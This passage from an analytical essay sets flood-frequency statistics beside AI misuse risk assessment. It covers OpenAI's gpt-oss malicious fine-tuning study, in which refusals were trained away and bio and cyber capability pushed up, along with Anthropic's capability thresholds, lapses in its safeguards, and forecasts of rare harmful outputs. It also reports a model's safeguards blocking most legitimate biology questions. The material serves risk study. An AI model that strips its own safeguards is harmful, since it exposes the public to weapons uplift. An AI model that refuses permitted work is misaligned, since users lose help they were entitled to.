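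To check whether the Athens result was a fluke, Koutsoyiannis generated 1,000 artificial records of 34 years each from a curve with the heavier tail. The test failed to reject the Gumbel distribution in about three-quarters of them, although none of the records came from it. With 136 years of data, the test still failed to reject it in 23% of cases. At a return period of 10,000 years, which engineers used for most dam spillways in Greece, the Gumbel curve fitted to all 136 years of the Athens record gave half as much rainfall as the GEV curve.

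Koutsoyiannis suggests that the Gumbel distribution became popular partly because short records cannot show that it is wrong. It also has only two parameters to estimate and plots as a straight line on the graph paper engineers use. But among the distributions without an upper limit, it gives the lowest rainfall estimates at long return periods, and so the riskiest designs.

There is also a theoretical reason to expect a heavier tail. In one simulation, Koutsoyiannis drew storms from a distribution that switched at random between a milder state and a severe one, which applied a quarter of the time. The yearly maxima fitted the Gumbel curve well when the state stayed fixed, but with switching the largest maxima rose well above that curve, and the GEV curve fitted them instead. A climate that varies over decades may work this way, and a record that covers mainly mild decades would show little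 sign of the heavier tail.

### Klemeš's objection

Koutsoyiannis would replace a misleading curve with a better one, but Vít Klemeš, a hydrologist in British Columbia, thought that no curve could solve the problem. In *Tall Tales about Tails of Hydrological Distributions*, Klemeš (2000) attacked the claim that more refined mathematics had made extrapolated tails more accurate. In a passage that Koutsoyiannis quotes, Klemeš wrote that the modern curves were no better for rare events, and quite likely worse, than the ones engineers had extended by eye fifty years earlier.

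Klemeš (1993), in *Probability of extreme hydrometeorological events*, explains why. The statistician P. A. P. Moran pointed out in 1957 that nobody knows the true form of the distribution, so the analyst has to guess it. The part that matters lies far from the observations, and Moran wrote that no "mathematical sleight of hand" could overcome this. A good fit to ordinary floods is weak evidence about extraordinary ones, which may have different causes. For example, a river's 60-year record might contain only spring snowmelt floods, while its worst flood would come from a tropical storm. No curve fitted to the snowmelt floods would reveal the storm. Klemeš concluded that better estimates would have to come from the physics of storms and floods, "not from more mathematics".

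Klemeš also denied that such probabilities are scientific. The Earth's history happens once, so nobody can rerun it to see how often a flood occurs. In *Improbable Probabilities of Extreme Floods and Droughts* he complained that "we have no hydrology of disasters; we only have a disaster of hydrology". He called the probabilities a rationale, meaning a reasonable way to make decisions, though no one can prove or disprove it.

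This is a serious problem for the claim that a stated probability can be checked. Checking against many gauges is a fair answer for 1,000-year rainfall, because a wrong estimate would show up within a few decades. For a million-year flood, Klemeš seems to be right, because there will be no record to test the figure against, though it may still help an engineer compare two designs.

Instead, he built extreme storms from their parts. At Coquitlam Lake in British Columbia, he took the wettest day of each of 40 years and separated its rainfall into three factors. One was the moisture in the air, and the other two measured how efficiently the weather system and the mountains turned that moisture into rain. He then recombined the factors across years, for example pairing one year's moisture with the efficiencies from two other years. Forty values of each factor allow up to 64,000 combinations,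 many of them wetter than anything on record.

Under Klemeš's rules, an analyst with 40 years of data could extend each factor only to a frequency of about one in 80. But the probability of three independent factors all reaching their one-in-80 values together is one in 512,000. Very rare storms can therefore come from individually unremarkable factors, and Klemeš thought most extremes did arise from unusual combinations.

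The result depends heavily on whether the factors are independent. At Coquitlam, the moistest air tended not to coincide with the strongest mountain effect, and Klemeš adjusted for this. He claimed to estimate only the probability's order of magnitude.

Klemeš took the three factors from the procedure for estimating probable maximum precipitation (PMP). He thought the name was misleading but considered the procedure a rational attempt to construct an extreme event. He used every feasible combination of the factors instead of only the worst one, which let him assign probabilities to the large storms. He objected to the extrapolated curve, but he agreed with the statisticians that a designer should know roughly how likely the design storm is.

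### When the odds change

The methods described so far assume that the climate is stationary, meaning that the chance of a flood of a given size is the same every year. Klemeš pointed out that this creates a paradox, because statisticians want a long record, but the longer the record, the less believable it is that conditions stayed the same throughout. Twenty years of floods may describe the present climate quite well, but a record of 20,000 years would reach back into the last ice age, when some of today's rivers did not exist.

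In 2018, NOAA raised its estimate of the 100-year rainfall over 24 hours around Houston from 13 inches to 18. According to NOAA's *Data is used in infrastructure design and flood risk management*, amounts previously classified as 100-year rainfall became 25-year rainfall. The annual risk for a drain designed to the old 100-year estimate was therefore 4%, not 1%.

A warming climate explains only part of the change. The old estimates dated from the 1960s and 1970s, and NOAA attributed the new ones to decades of additional data, more gauges and better methods. It still calculated them as if the climate were stationary. Nielsen-Gammon, the Texas state climatologist, estimated that climate change had increased extreme rainfall in the area by 11% to 15% over 60 years. He attributed the rest of the observed increase to unusual storms, such as Hurricane Harvey in 2017, that happened to strike there.

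Nielsen-Gammon estimated that the true 100-year values for the present climate were 10% to 12% lower than NOAA's new ones. He expected warming to raise them above NOAA's around the middle of the century. An estimate that is too high now can therefore become too low during the life of a bridge or dam designed to it.

Even a modest trend can change the odds considerably. If all floods in the example river with a shape of 0.1 became 13% larger, the old 100-year flood would occur about once every 50 years, and the old 10,000-year flood about once every 4,100 years.

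Statisticians can allow for a trend by letting the location or scale of the curve change over time. NOAA is doing this in its next national rainfall atlas, Atlas 15. As of May 2026, NOAA expected preliminary estimates for the contiguous United States in September 2026 (*Hydrometeorological Design Studies Center Progress Report*, 2026). A trial version for Montana included a second volume of climate-model projections, but by 2025 NOAA planned a single volume of present-day estimates (Smith, 2025), so a dam designer would still have to judge how the odds will change over the next century. NOAA also plans to keep the 1,000-year rainfall as its limit, well short of what designers of high-hazard dams need.

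### Finding more data

Statisticians have three main ways to reduce extrapolation: pooling records from many places, looking for traces of ancient floods, and simulating weather that never happened.

Pooling works because the shape is the hardest parameter to estimate locally and may be similar across a region. For its current atlas, NOAA takes the location and scale from each gauge but averages the information about the tail over many gauges. Koutsoyiannis used a much larger pool, Hershfield's 95,000 station-years of rainfall data from 2,645 gauges, which averaged only about 36 years each. The pooled data gave a shape of 0.13, with slightly lower values in wetter places. His formula gives a shape of about 0.15 for a gauge whose wettest day of the year averages 60 mm.

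Pooling data from several rivers can make the estimate much more precise. With 50 years of data from one river and an estimated shape of 0.1, the range within two standard errors is about −0.1 to 0.3. If the location and scale in the example stay fixed, the 10,000-year flood could be anywhere from about 280 to 1,580 cubic metres per second. Pooling 20 such rivers would narrow that range to about 450 to 700, if they had the same shape and their floods were independent.

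Rivers in one region share many storms, so 20 neighbouring records contain less information than 20 independent ones. The analyst must also decide which sites to group together. Nielsen-Gammon knew of no reason why storms like Harvey should be more likely in Texas than on the rest of the northern Gulf Coast. When he used data from a wider stretch of coast, the rainfall estimates for the Houston area fell by 1% to 18%, with the largest reductions for the rarest rainfall. Meteorologists make much the same judgement when they decide where the Smethport storm could have happened, so the statistical method does not avoid it. But the effect of a doubtful choice is easier to measure with the statistical method, because the analyst can redraw the region and recalculate the probability.

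Neighbouring gauges can also expose mistakes. During Hurricane Floyd in 1999, an observer at Murfreesboro, North Carolina, recorded 11.10 inches of rain, but the official archive listed 1.10. NOAA staff found the error while preparing new estimates for the East Coast. The largest values in a record strongly influence the fitted tail, so one missing digit can affect the fit.

Evidence of ancient floods extends the record back in time. A flood in a canyon may leave silt high on the walls, and geologists can date the silt and estimate how much water it took to reach that height. Old trees may carry scars from floating debris. Bulletin 17C allows analysts to include such evidence, as ASFPM's *USGS Publishes Bulletin 17C* describes. Analysts rarely know the exact flow for each ancient year, but they may know that the water never rose above a certain ledge. The bulletin's fitting method, the Expected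 Moments Algorithm, can use a range or an upper limit in place of an exact measurement.

Suppose only a flow above 400 cubic metres per second could reach a certain ledge on the example river, and geologists can tell from the silt there how often that happened in the last 2,000 years. The expected number of such floods is about 0.1 if the shape is 0, about 2 if it is 0.1, and about 8 if it is 0.2. If the geologists find no silt, a shape of 0.2 becomes very hard to believe, although 50 years of measurements could not have ruled it out.

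This evidence has its own weaknesses, because silt can wash away, a riverbed can move, and the climate was different 2,000 years ago. It also doesn't always support the statisticians' case. In a 1993 paper that the National Academies cite, Enzel and colleagues presented evidence from ancient floods for a natural upper bound on floods in the Colorado River basin.

The National Academies' long-term proposal is to run a detailed climate model many times, changing the starting conditions slightly each time. Each run produces different storms under the same climate, and the set of runs is called a large ensemble. Researchers could then estimate the probability of extreme rainfall from far more years than any gauge has recorded, and repeat the exercise for a warmer climate. This partly meets Klemeš's demand for physics, since the storms come from equations for air and water rather than from a curve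 fitted to past records.

Even with simulation, estimates for the rarest storms will require some extrapolation. About 100,000 simulated years would contain ten storms at the 10,000-year level, but ten at the 10-million-year level would require 100 million years. Adding runs also does not remove the model's errors, because every run shares them. The models need a resolution of about a kilometre to reproduce the storms that matter, but the National Academies warn that finer resolution alone does not guarantee realistic rainfall, because the results also depend on how the model approximates turbulence and raindrop formation. They want researchers to test the models against real extreme storms before anyone relies on them for dam design, and expect usable estimates within about a decade of their 2024 review.

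## The case for worst-case bounds on AI misuse

Hardly anyone has yet attempted a mass-casualty attack with an AI model's help, so a developer worried about such attacks has almost no record to study, whereas hydrologists who distrust a fitted curve can look for traces of older floods. A worst-case bound lets the developer decide without such a record.

The developer assumes that someone will get past the safeguards, has a skilled team measure the most harm the model could then help that person do, and releases the model only if that harm is tolerable.

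Part of the appeal of this is that a developer that is right about the uplift being tiny doesn't need to know how often its safeguards fail, and can be badly wrong about the number of attackers. In the earlier invented example, 100 serious attempts a year, a 10% failure rate per attempt and an uplift of one percentage point gave one additional catastrophe a decade. If the safeguards fail every time but the uplift is only a thousandth of a percentage point, the expected number is 100 × 1 × 0.00001 = 0.001 a year, or one in a thousand years. With ten times as many attackers, it is one in a century.

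Safeguards can also fail in ways that no estimate of their failure rate would include. In August 2026, *Anthropic Risk Report* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Anthropic's bioweapon classifiers had been off for 133 million exchanges with contractors over 11 months. The contractors were presumably not building weapons. But measuring how often the classifiers missed a dangerous request would not have revealed this gap, because that rate only covers requests the classifiers check.

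The argument for worst-case bounds is most persuasive for open-weight models. A model's weights are the numbers set during training, and anyone who has them can run the model on their own computers and alter it. A company that hosts a model can repair a weak safeguard or withdraw the model, as Anthropic did with Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. It can do neither for copies that people have already downloaded.

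### The gpt-oss study

OpenAI faced this decision in August 2025 with two open-weight models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b. The company wrote in its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) that determined attackers could retrain the models to cause harm, and that it would then have no way to add protections or revoke access.

Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), all at OpenAI, argued in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* that testing how often an open model refuses dangerous requests does not measure the relevant risk, because an attacker can change the model after its release. Other developers of open models had usually reported such tests. The OpenAI team instead attacked gpt-oss-120b themselves using malicious fine-tuning, their term for further training a finished model for harmful ends.

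They first trained the model to stop refusing unsafe requests. Its refusal rate on these requests fell to nearly zero, with little or no loss of general ability. For an open model, it is therefore realistic to assume that safeguards fail. They then trained one version to be as capable as possible in the biology relevant to weapons, with practice in searching the web. They trained another to be as capable as possible at hacking, with practice on 264 security puzzles.

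Wallace and colleagues imagined an attacker with technical skill, good training software, relevant data and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but excluded anyone able to train a comparable model from scratch. The exclusion seems to depend more on expertise than on computing costs. OpenAI reports that the original training run took 2.1 million hours on H100 chips. At two dollars an hour, that would cost $4.2 million, which is within the attacker's budget.

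OpenAI's safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, has a threshold called "High" capability. In biology, a model reaches it if it gives novices meaningful help, beyond what they could get elsewhere, in creating a known biological threat. The team compared the retrained model with OpenAI's o3, an earlier closed model that the company had judged to be below High. For the biology tests, they used a version of o3 that did not refuse.

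| Biology test | What it measures | Expert score | Retrained gpt-oss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-form questions | Knowledge of the stages of making a biological threat | About 20% | Above the experts, below o3 |
| Tacit knowledge | Know-how that is hard to find in print | 63% for a strong individual, 80% for the experts' most common answers | Between the two expert scores, one point above o3 |
| ProtocolQA | Finding errors in published lab procedures | 54% | Below the experts and o3 |
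| TroubleshootingBench | Finding errors in unpublished lab procedures | 36.4% | Below the experts and o3 |

The model card, which covers the final release version, shows o3 ahead on tacit knowledge too. On ProtocolQA, every model scored below the median expert's 42%. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, ran four more tests, on which the retrained model did about as well as o3 on average.

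In cybersecurity, the extra training achieved little. Scores on professional-level puzzles rose slightly, within the margin of error, and stayed below o3's. No model completed an attack on a simulated computer network without hints. Most failures had little to do with hacking and came from misjudging time limits, mishandling tools or dropping promising approaches too early.

Real attackers can keep trying, so Wallace and colleagues also fitted a curve to the puzzle results and estimated that the model would need 367 tries per puzzle to solve three-quarters of the professional set. They thought a well-funded attacker might manage that many when searching public code for flaws, but that needing so many would deter someone trying to stay unnoticed on a live system. Even a study designed to find the worst case relied on extrapolation to account for repeated attempts.

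OpenAI also asked whether releasing gpt-oss would make the best openly available model much more dangerous. The retrained gpt-oss generally did better in biology than three other open models, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking. On SecureBio's tests it beat DeepSeek R1-0528, with web browsing, by about three to five points. But on most biology tests, at least one existing open model scored at or near the level of gpt-oss as released. Wallace and colleagues concluded that the release might add a small amount of new biological capability without moving the frontier significantly.

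OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the results and concluded that even the retrained model did not reach High in either field. The company released the weights on August 5, 2025. Wallace and colleagues write that their findings contributed to the decision.

### METR's review

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the method before the release. OpenAI limited METR's recommendations to those that concerned catastrophic risk and that the company could carry out in 14 business days. METR did not assess whether OpenAI should release the weights.

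It made 17 recommendations and marked six as urgent. OpenAI reported adopting nine. METR's own tally is eight implemented and one partly addressed.

Several recommendations concerned ProtocolQA, the only one of four biology tests on which o3 had not beaten the experts. A model that passed it might well count as High. METR asked OpenAI to train the attack version on material closer to that test. OpenAI did so, using lab procedures into which o3 had inserted errors, and the model still fell short of the experts. This makes the result much more convincing, since an attacker might have tried the same training.

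OpenAI only partly addressed the recommendation that it publish clear criteria for classifying a model as High. The model card gives indicative scores for some tests, such as 36.4% on TroubleshootingBench, but does not specify which combination of scores would qualify a model as High. OpenAI replied that it decides through "a holistic process". When METR raised the matter again, OpenAI said it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry, but it did not share them or the reasoning behind them.

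A worst-case argument needs both an estimate of the worst outcome and a limit to compare it with. Outsiders could examine the estimate in some detail, but they had to trust OpenAI about the limit, which is a serious gap in the argument. The estimate may also have been close to the limit, because METR describes o3 as close to the High threshold and the retrained gpt-oss matched o3 on some tests.

METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI had to approve METR's account. At OpenAI's request, METR removed a reference to an earlier draft of the study. It reports that its conclusions did not change.

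### Capability elicitation and the storm catalogue

Capability elicitation means drawing out the most a model can do. Even thorough testers see only what the model did for them, and someone else may get more out of it. OpenAI noted that its cybersecurity scores were probably "lower bounds on model capability". The study's worst-case estimate is therefore a lower bound on the true worst case.

The storm catalogue used to estimate the probable maximum precipitation (PMP) is incomplete too, but meteorologists at least scale up the rainfall of recorded storms. Wallace and colleagues trained the model harder than most attackers could, but they did not raise its scores to allow for what they had missed. If a model scores 30% on a test with a limit of 36.4%, and a more skilled team could raise that score by a quarter, the true figure is 37.5%, which is over the limit.

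The team acknowledged what they might have missed. Their training dataset was fairly small and contained no examples of real, previously unknown software flaws. They used simple tools, though other researchers had improved results by letting a model divide work among several copies of itself. They did not restore the hazardous biology that OpenAI had filtered out of the original training data. One outside reviewer wanted OpenAI to rerun all the tests, generating several answers each time and picking the best. OpenAI declined because it had tried this on some tests and expected little improvement on the rest.

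Some evidence suggests that the team came near the limit of their methods. In cybersecurity, they tried several other ways to improve the model's performance, and none added more than four percentage points. In biology, taking the most common answer from many attempts did not help. But a method the team didn't try might still work better.

Anthropic has had trouble with both elicitation and margins. In October 2024 it disclosed on its policy page (Anthropic, 2026) that some of its evaluations had lacked basic elicitation techniques. Its first policy had included a sixfold buffer for growth in model scale. The company admitted that its techniques could not give confident predictions about such a buffer and that it had relied on observation and rough forecasts instead.

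An AI developer has one advantage over a meteorologist in that it can run more attacks on its own model at any time, while the meteorologist must wait for the next great storm. But a release deadline limits how many attacks the developer can run, and the people who set the deadline usually want to release the model.

### Moving baselines and better tools

The answer to OpenAI's second question, whether gpt-oss went much beyond existing open models, depends on what other companies have released. At first OpenAI compared gpt-oss mainly with DeepSeek R1-0528, which the retrained gpt-oss generally beat on SecureBio's tests. Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking came out during the work, and OpenAI then concluded that gpt-oss did not significantly advance the field. Those releases did not change how much harm a person could do with gpt-oss.

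A rule of this kind can permit a series of small increases that add up to a dangerous level of capability. Suppose the best open model scores 40 on some test, experts consider 60 dangerous, and each new release beats the previous best by three points. Every developer can truthfully report a small increase, and the seventh release scores 61. Wallace and colleagues warn of this and recommend that developers also consider absolute risk. OpenAI also applied an absolute standard, the High threshold, so the lack of a published criterion for it matters more.

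The comparison was also uneven because the team retrained only their own model, so they underestimated what an attacker could do with the other three. They reply that most differences in set-up favoured gpt-oss, so a rival that scored higher probably was more capable. This is a fair answer to the narrow question of added risk, but it also implies that the worst case for the models already available was worse than anyone had measured.

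The bound also covers only the attackers OpenAI assumed. It reasonably leaves out people who can train their own comparable model, since they would gain little from downloading OpenAI's. But METR points out that a biology start-up could retrain gpt-oss extensively for legitimate research and publish the new weights, which a novice could then use without doing any of the retraining. METR notes that this case fell outside OpenAI's threat model.

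Bounds of this kind also become outdated. The model was weak at hacking mainly because it planned poorly and used tools clumsily, which better supporting software might correct without any change to the weights. PMP estimates become outdated too, but regulators can order changes to a dam when a new estimate arrives, whereas OpenAI cannot change weights it has already released. Wallace and colleagues expect that even small open models may reach High capability if progress continues. They call for research into models that resist harmful retraining and more investment in society's defences against biological and cyber threats.

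### Dangers that a developer cannot rule out

A weaker version of the worst-case rule applies when tests are inconclusive. If a developer cannot show that a model lacks a dangerous ability, the developer acts as though the model has it. This usually means adding safeguards rather than withholding the model.

In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stronger protections because it could not rule out that the model needed them. The company's Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework first published in 2023, set capability thresholds and required stronger protections for any model that crossed one. AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) covers chemical and biological weapons in the hands of people with fairly modest resources and expertise. Its protections include classifiers that block dangerous content and tighter security for the model's weights. According to a summary of Anthropic's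 *System card* (2025), the company ran trials of how much Opus 4 helped people plan to acquire bioweapons, along with virology tests and attacks by outside experts, and still could not rule out that the model gave the kind of help ASL-3 was meant to guard against. Anthropic called its use of ASL-3 a "precautionary and provisional action", as quoted in Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*. It released the less capable Claude Sonnet 4 under the lower standard, ASL-2.

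The case for this rule is that leaving out necessary safeguards does far more harm than adding unnecessary ones. Suppose unnecessary safeguards do one unit of harm, counting both money and wrongly blocked questions, while leaving out necessary ones does a thousand. If the safeguards work, a developer should add them whenever the chance that the model is dangerous exceeds one in a thousand. Nobody can rule out a dangerous ability with complete certainty, so a developer applying the words "cannot rule out" must in practice decide how small a chance to ignore. Dam engineers make the same unstated choice when they adopt a PMP estimate.

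By February 2026 the inconclusive cases had become routine. In explaining the policy's third version, Anthropic (2026) described a "zone of ambiguity" in biology. Its models passed most of the quick tests, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but those tests did not establish that the risk was high. Anthropic had supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, and the results were still ambiguous, partly because more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished. These changes make extrapolation harder than it is for a hydrologist with a short record, who can expect the river to be much the same next year.

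Williams and Freund report in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that under its new policy, Anthropic still commits to at least ASL-3 protections for models that reach its chemical and biological thresholds, whatever its competitors do. But it dropped its commitment to pause if it could not put adequate protections in place, arguing that pausing alone would let less careful developers take the lead. Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that oversees the company, must approve any report that justifies a release partly by how little risk the model adds to what others have already created.

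The 2026 policy defines two capability thresholds for biological and chemical weapons. A model meets CB-1 if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon, and CB-2 if it could replace the rare experts a team would need to develop a new one.

In its system cards, the safety reports it publishes with its models, Anthropic has since placed one model after another between CB-1 and CB-2. In June 2026 it treated Claude Mythos 5 as having CB-1 capabilities and judged that it fell short of CB-2, but called this "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models. In September it reached the same verdict on Mythos 5.1 "with some uncertainty", and released Fable 5.1, the version for general use, with the biological safeguards it already used for an earlier Fable model. Anthropic also treats Claude Sonnet 5.5 as having CB-1 capabilities, and released it with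 the same chemical and biological protections as Claude Opus 5. In November it judged that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed CB-2 either. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agreed with that conclusion but doubted that the tests behind it would catch a sudden jump in ability beforehand.

### The burden of proof

A run of "not crossed" verdicts may reflect what the models can do, or how hard it is to prove the opposite. CB-2 describes the end of a long process, the development of a new weapon, which no responsible company would carry out as a test. Evidence that a model has crossed the threshold will therefore always be incomplete. But an assessor can conclude that it has not by finding only one step at which the model still falls short.

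Suppose a weapons project needs five kinds of rare expert and a model can replace four of them. The verdict that the threshold was "not crossed" would be correct, but it would not reflect that a group now has to recruit only one such expert instead of five.

In May 2026, shortly before the closest decisions about whether a model had reached the CB-2 threshold, Anthropic also revised its definition to "better track the threat model of concern". According to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, the older wording was about assisting moderately resourced teams with expert backing. Under the newer wording, a model has to substitute for world-leading specialists through the whole development of a novel weapon. Anthropic calls this a clarification, not a change of substance. Yet in June it wrote that Mythos 5 without safeguards could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat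 actors", which looks closer to the old definition. The old definition was vague and a clearer one is useful, but the revision is harder to accept as neutral because it also raised the threshold just as the models approached it.

A company also has an incentive to find that its model has not crossed a threshold. Williams and Freund report that Anthropic cited this incentive as one reason for rewriting its policy, because under the old rules, declaring a threshold crossed could trigger very costly protections or even a pause.

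Time pressure is another reason to use worst-case bounds. *Parv Mahajan's Shortform* reports that Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, roughly matched or beat Mythos 5 on nearly every automated biology test. Anthropic did not run studies with human participants because it lacked time. It judged Opus 5 probably less dangerous because it was a weaker model in general and an early version had done worse on one long biological task. Mahajan agrees with the conclusion but considers the reasoning deeply flawed. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* also notes that the later CB-2 finding depends heavily on labor-intensive evaluations. If those evaluations are needed to tell two models apart, a developer that skips them has little basis for ranking the models.

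Anthropic can reply that it doesn't wait for a positive finding before acting. It adopted ASL-3 for Opus 4 without one, and it has kept strong biological safeguards on models that it places below CB-2. In February 2026, it also acknowledged that ruling out a different threshold, for automated AI research, required assessments "more subjective than we would like". It began publishing a separate report on the risk of sabotage by its models instead of relying only on those assessments. The new policy also recommends that, at certain thresholds, developers make a "strong argument" that a model will not make catastrophic harm significantly more likely. That would put the burden of proof on the developer, but Williams and Freund point out that Anthropic recommends this for the whole industry and has not promised to do it regardless of what others do.

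Developers could shift the burden of proof, without overstating what they know, by setting intermediate thresholds in advance. These would be based on results they can measure, such as how much time the model saves a trained biologist on one difficult step or how often an expert has to correct it. Partial evidence would then trigger stronger protections automatically.

### When the worst case is intolerable

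Mythos 5 would probably fail a strict worst-case test, because Anthropic found that without safeguards it could significantly help well-resourced groups that want chemical or biological weapons. A developer that relied only on a worst-case bound would have kept such a model from the public or removed the knowledge that made it dangerous.

Anthropic relied on safeguards instead. It launched Claude Fable 5, the version for general use, with almost all biology questions blocked. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* explained that skilled attackers can make dangerous work look like ordinary research. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the company cut the blocks by about 85% in August 2026 because they were stopping too many legitimate questions. It kept blocking fields such as virology and toxicology. If we assume that the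 safeguards on a model like this will fail, we can only conclude that the company should not release it. Anyone who wants to defend a release has to estimate how often the safeguards will fail.

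## The case for extrapolating rare AI failures from tests

Estimating the rate of a rare failure by counting failures takes a very large number of tests. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* that measuring a rate of one in 100,000 takes around a million answers, which would contain about ten failures. Most safety tests have a few thousand queries at most, while deployed models answer billions a day.

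The case for extrapolation is that a test contains information about failures it did not trigger. A language model picks each token (a word or part of a word) at random according to a set of probabilities, so it may answer a question tomorrow that it refused today. Suppose one query has a one-in-a-billion chance of producing a harmful answer and another has a one-in-100 chance. If the tester asks each once, the model will probably refuse both, and a pass-or-fail test will record the same result. Hydrologists can extrapolate to rare floods because they measure the height of ordinary ones, not just whether a dam overtopped. The probability that a query produces a harmful answer gives AI testers a similar measurement.

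Testers can sometimes calculate that probability without waiting for the harmful answer to appear. If an answer is ten tokens long and the model would choose each token with probability 1/4, the whole answer has probability (1/4)^10, or about one in a million. A developer can read those token probabilities from the model in a single pass.

Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton posed a narrower version of the problem in 2024, asking how often a model would rank one particular token first when its input came from a specified random distribution. Their model always chose its top-ranked token, so only the input was random. One of their methods searched for inputs that would produce the token. Parulekar and Liu report in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) that this method often found none for the rarest tokens and returned an estimate of zero.

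Another of Wu and Hilton's methods used activations, the numbers a model computes internally from its input. It split each activation into two parts and paired every first part with every second part, so 1,000 inputs gave a million combinations. Klemeš used a similar method on rainfall at Coquitlam Lake, and the accuracy of both methods depends on how independent the parts are. Parulekar and Liu found that the activation method tended to overestimate rare events.

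Their own method breaks a rare event into a chain of more common ones. If a tenth of cases reach the first event in the chain, a tenth of those reach the second, and so on, the sixth has a probability of one in a million. On small models, for probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion, this method usually did better than the older one when overestimates and underestimates counted equally. When underestimates counted much more heavily, the older method could do better because it tended to overestimate. So a developer has to decide which kind of error is worse before choosing an estimator.

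### The straight-line forecast

Jones and colleagues use a small test to forecast how dangerous the worst query in a large deployment will be. They start with *p*, the probability that a given query draws the harmful output, and convert it to a score:

**ψ = −ln(−ln p)**

The score rises with *p*, from about −2.63 when *p* is one in a million to −2.22 when it is one in 10,000.

The next step is to rank the queries. In a test of 1,000, the highest score marks the top 0.1% of queries and the tenth-highest marks the top 1%. Let *S* be the share of queries that score at least ψ. Jones and colleagues plot the logarithm of *S* against the score for the ten highest queries and fit a straight line:

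**ln S = aψ + b**

The slope *a* is negative, because fewer queries reach higher scores. To forecast for *n* queries, they look for the score that only one query in *n* reaches, so *S* is 1/*n* and ln *S* is −ln *n*. Solving for the score gives:

**ψ(n) = −(ln n + b)/a**

The last step converts the score back to a probability, *p* = exp(−exp(−ψ)). (The formula in the original paper has a minus sign in front of *b*, which seems to be a slip. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training ML Models with Predictable Failures*, give the version with a plus.)

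As an invented example, suppose that in a test of 1,000 queries, *p* is one in a million at the top 1% and one in 10,000 at the top 0.1%. A line through those two points has a slope of about −5.68 and an intercept of about −19.5. It gives these forecasts:

| Number of queries | *p* of the worst query, as a power of ten | As a percentage |
|---|---|---|
| 100 (measured) | 10^−6 | 0.0001% |
| 1,000 (measured) | 10^−4 | 0.01% |
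| 10,000 | 10^−2.67 | 0.2% |
| 100,000 | 10^−1.78 | 1.7% |
| 1,000,000 | 10^−1.19 | 6.5% |

Each time the number of queries grows tenfold, the exponent shrinks by a third. Readers can also use the table to check the sign of *b*. With a minus sign, the formula gives about 99% for 100 queries, but the tester measured one in a million.

If the tester in this example had asked each of the 1,000 queries once, the model would almost certainly have passed every time. Yet the forecast is that a million queries would include one that gets the answer about once in 15 tries. Someone who found that query and asked it 20 times would have about a 75% chance of getting the answer at least once.

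The word "worst" is slightly imprecise here, because the forecast is the level that one query in *n* exceeds on average. By the exposure formula, there is about a 63% chance that at least one of *n* queries exceeds it. As Schwarzer and Niekum point out, the actual worst query would therefore usually exceed the forecast even if the line were perfect.

Jones and colleagues expect the points to lie on a line because they assume that the scores have a Gumbel tail, which is straight on this kind of plot. They also offer an intuition from training, where language models' average error falls along a power law as developers add data and computing power. Trying more queries is a little like searching for longer. Assuming a Gumbel tail means setting the shape parameter to zero, which Koutsoyiannis distrusted for rainfall. Here the assumption applies to a transformed score, so the rainfall evidence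 doesn't count directly against it, but ten points can't establish it either.

### How accurate the forecasts were

Jones and colleagues tested the method on deployments small enough to measure in full. They used a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet without the usual refusals to write 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous substances, ten chemical and nine biological. They removed any query that contained the key word of the answer. They then treated a small random part of each collection as the test and a much larger part as the deployment, and compared the forecast from the test with what the deployment contained.

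The test sets held between 100 and 1,000 queries, and the deployments held between 10,000 and 90,000. The team tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base model behind each. For comparison, they also forecast with a log-normal method, which fits a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the ten highest.

| What they forecast | Straight line | Log-normal |
|---|---|---|
| *p* of the worst query: average log error | 1.7 | 2.4 |
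| *p* of the worst query: share of forecasts that were too low | 34% | 72% |
| Share of queries with *p* above a threshold: average log error | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Chance of at least one harmful answer: average log error | 1.3 | 2.5 |

A log error of 1 means the forecast is off by a factor of ten, so the average error of 1.7 for the worst query is a factor of about 50, compared with about 250 for the log-normal method. The gap between the methods was much larger for the share of queries above a threshold, because a modest error in the height of the tail greatly changes how many queries reach a given level. Similarly, a slightly heavier tail greatly changed the return periods in the river example.

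Jones and colleagues report that the worst-query forecast came within a factor of ten 72% of the time, apparently across all combinations of model, test size and deployment size, and 86% of the time when forecasting from 900 queries to 90,000. The other 72% in the table is how often the log-normal forecast was too low.

The forecasts outside the 72% include some very bad misses. If the 72% and the average log error of 1.7 cover the same forecasts, the accurate 72% can contribute at most 0.72 to that average. The other 28% must therefore have an average log error of at least 3.5, or a factor of more than 3,000. A single forecast will usually be roughly right but sometimes far off, and a developer relying on it gets no warning of which. The team suggests adding uncertainty estimates, which the method doesn't yet have.

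Increasing the test from 100 queries to 1,000 cut the average error for deployments of 10,000 queries from a factor of about 140 to about 19. But the fit still uses only the ten highest scores, so the forecast depends heavily on which queries happen to be sampled. If the top 0.1% in the invented example had come out at one in 100,000 instead of one in 10,000, the forecast for a million queries would have been 50 times lower, at 0.13% instead of 6.5%. A line fitted to ten points is less sensitive to chance than a line through two, but the ten highest scores from a single test can all be unusually low together.

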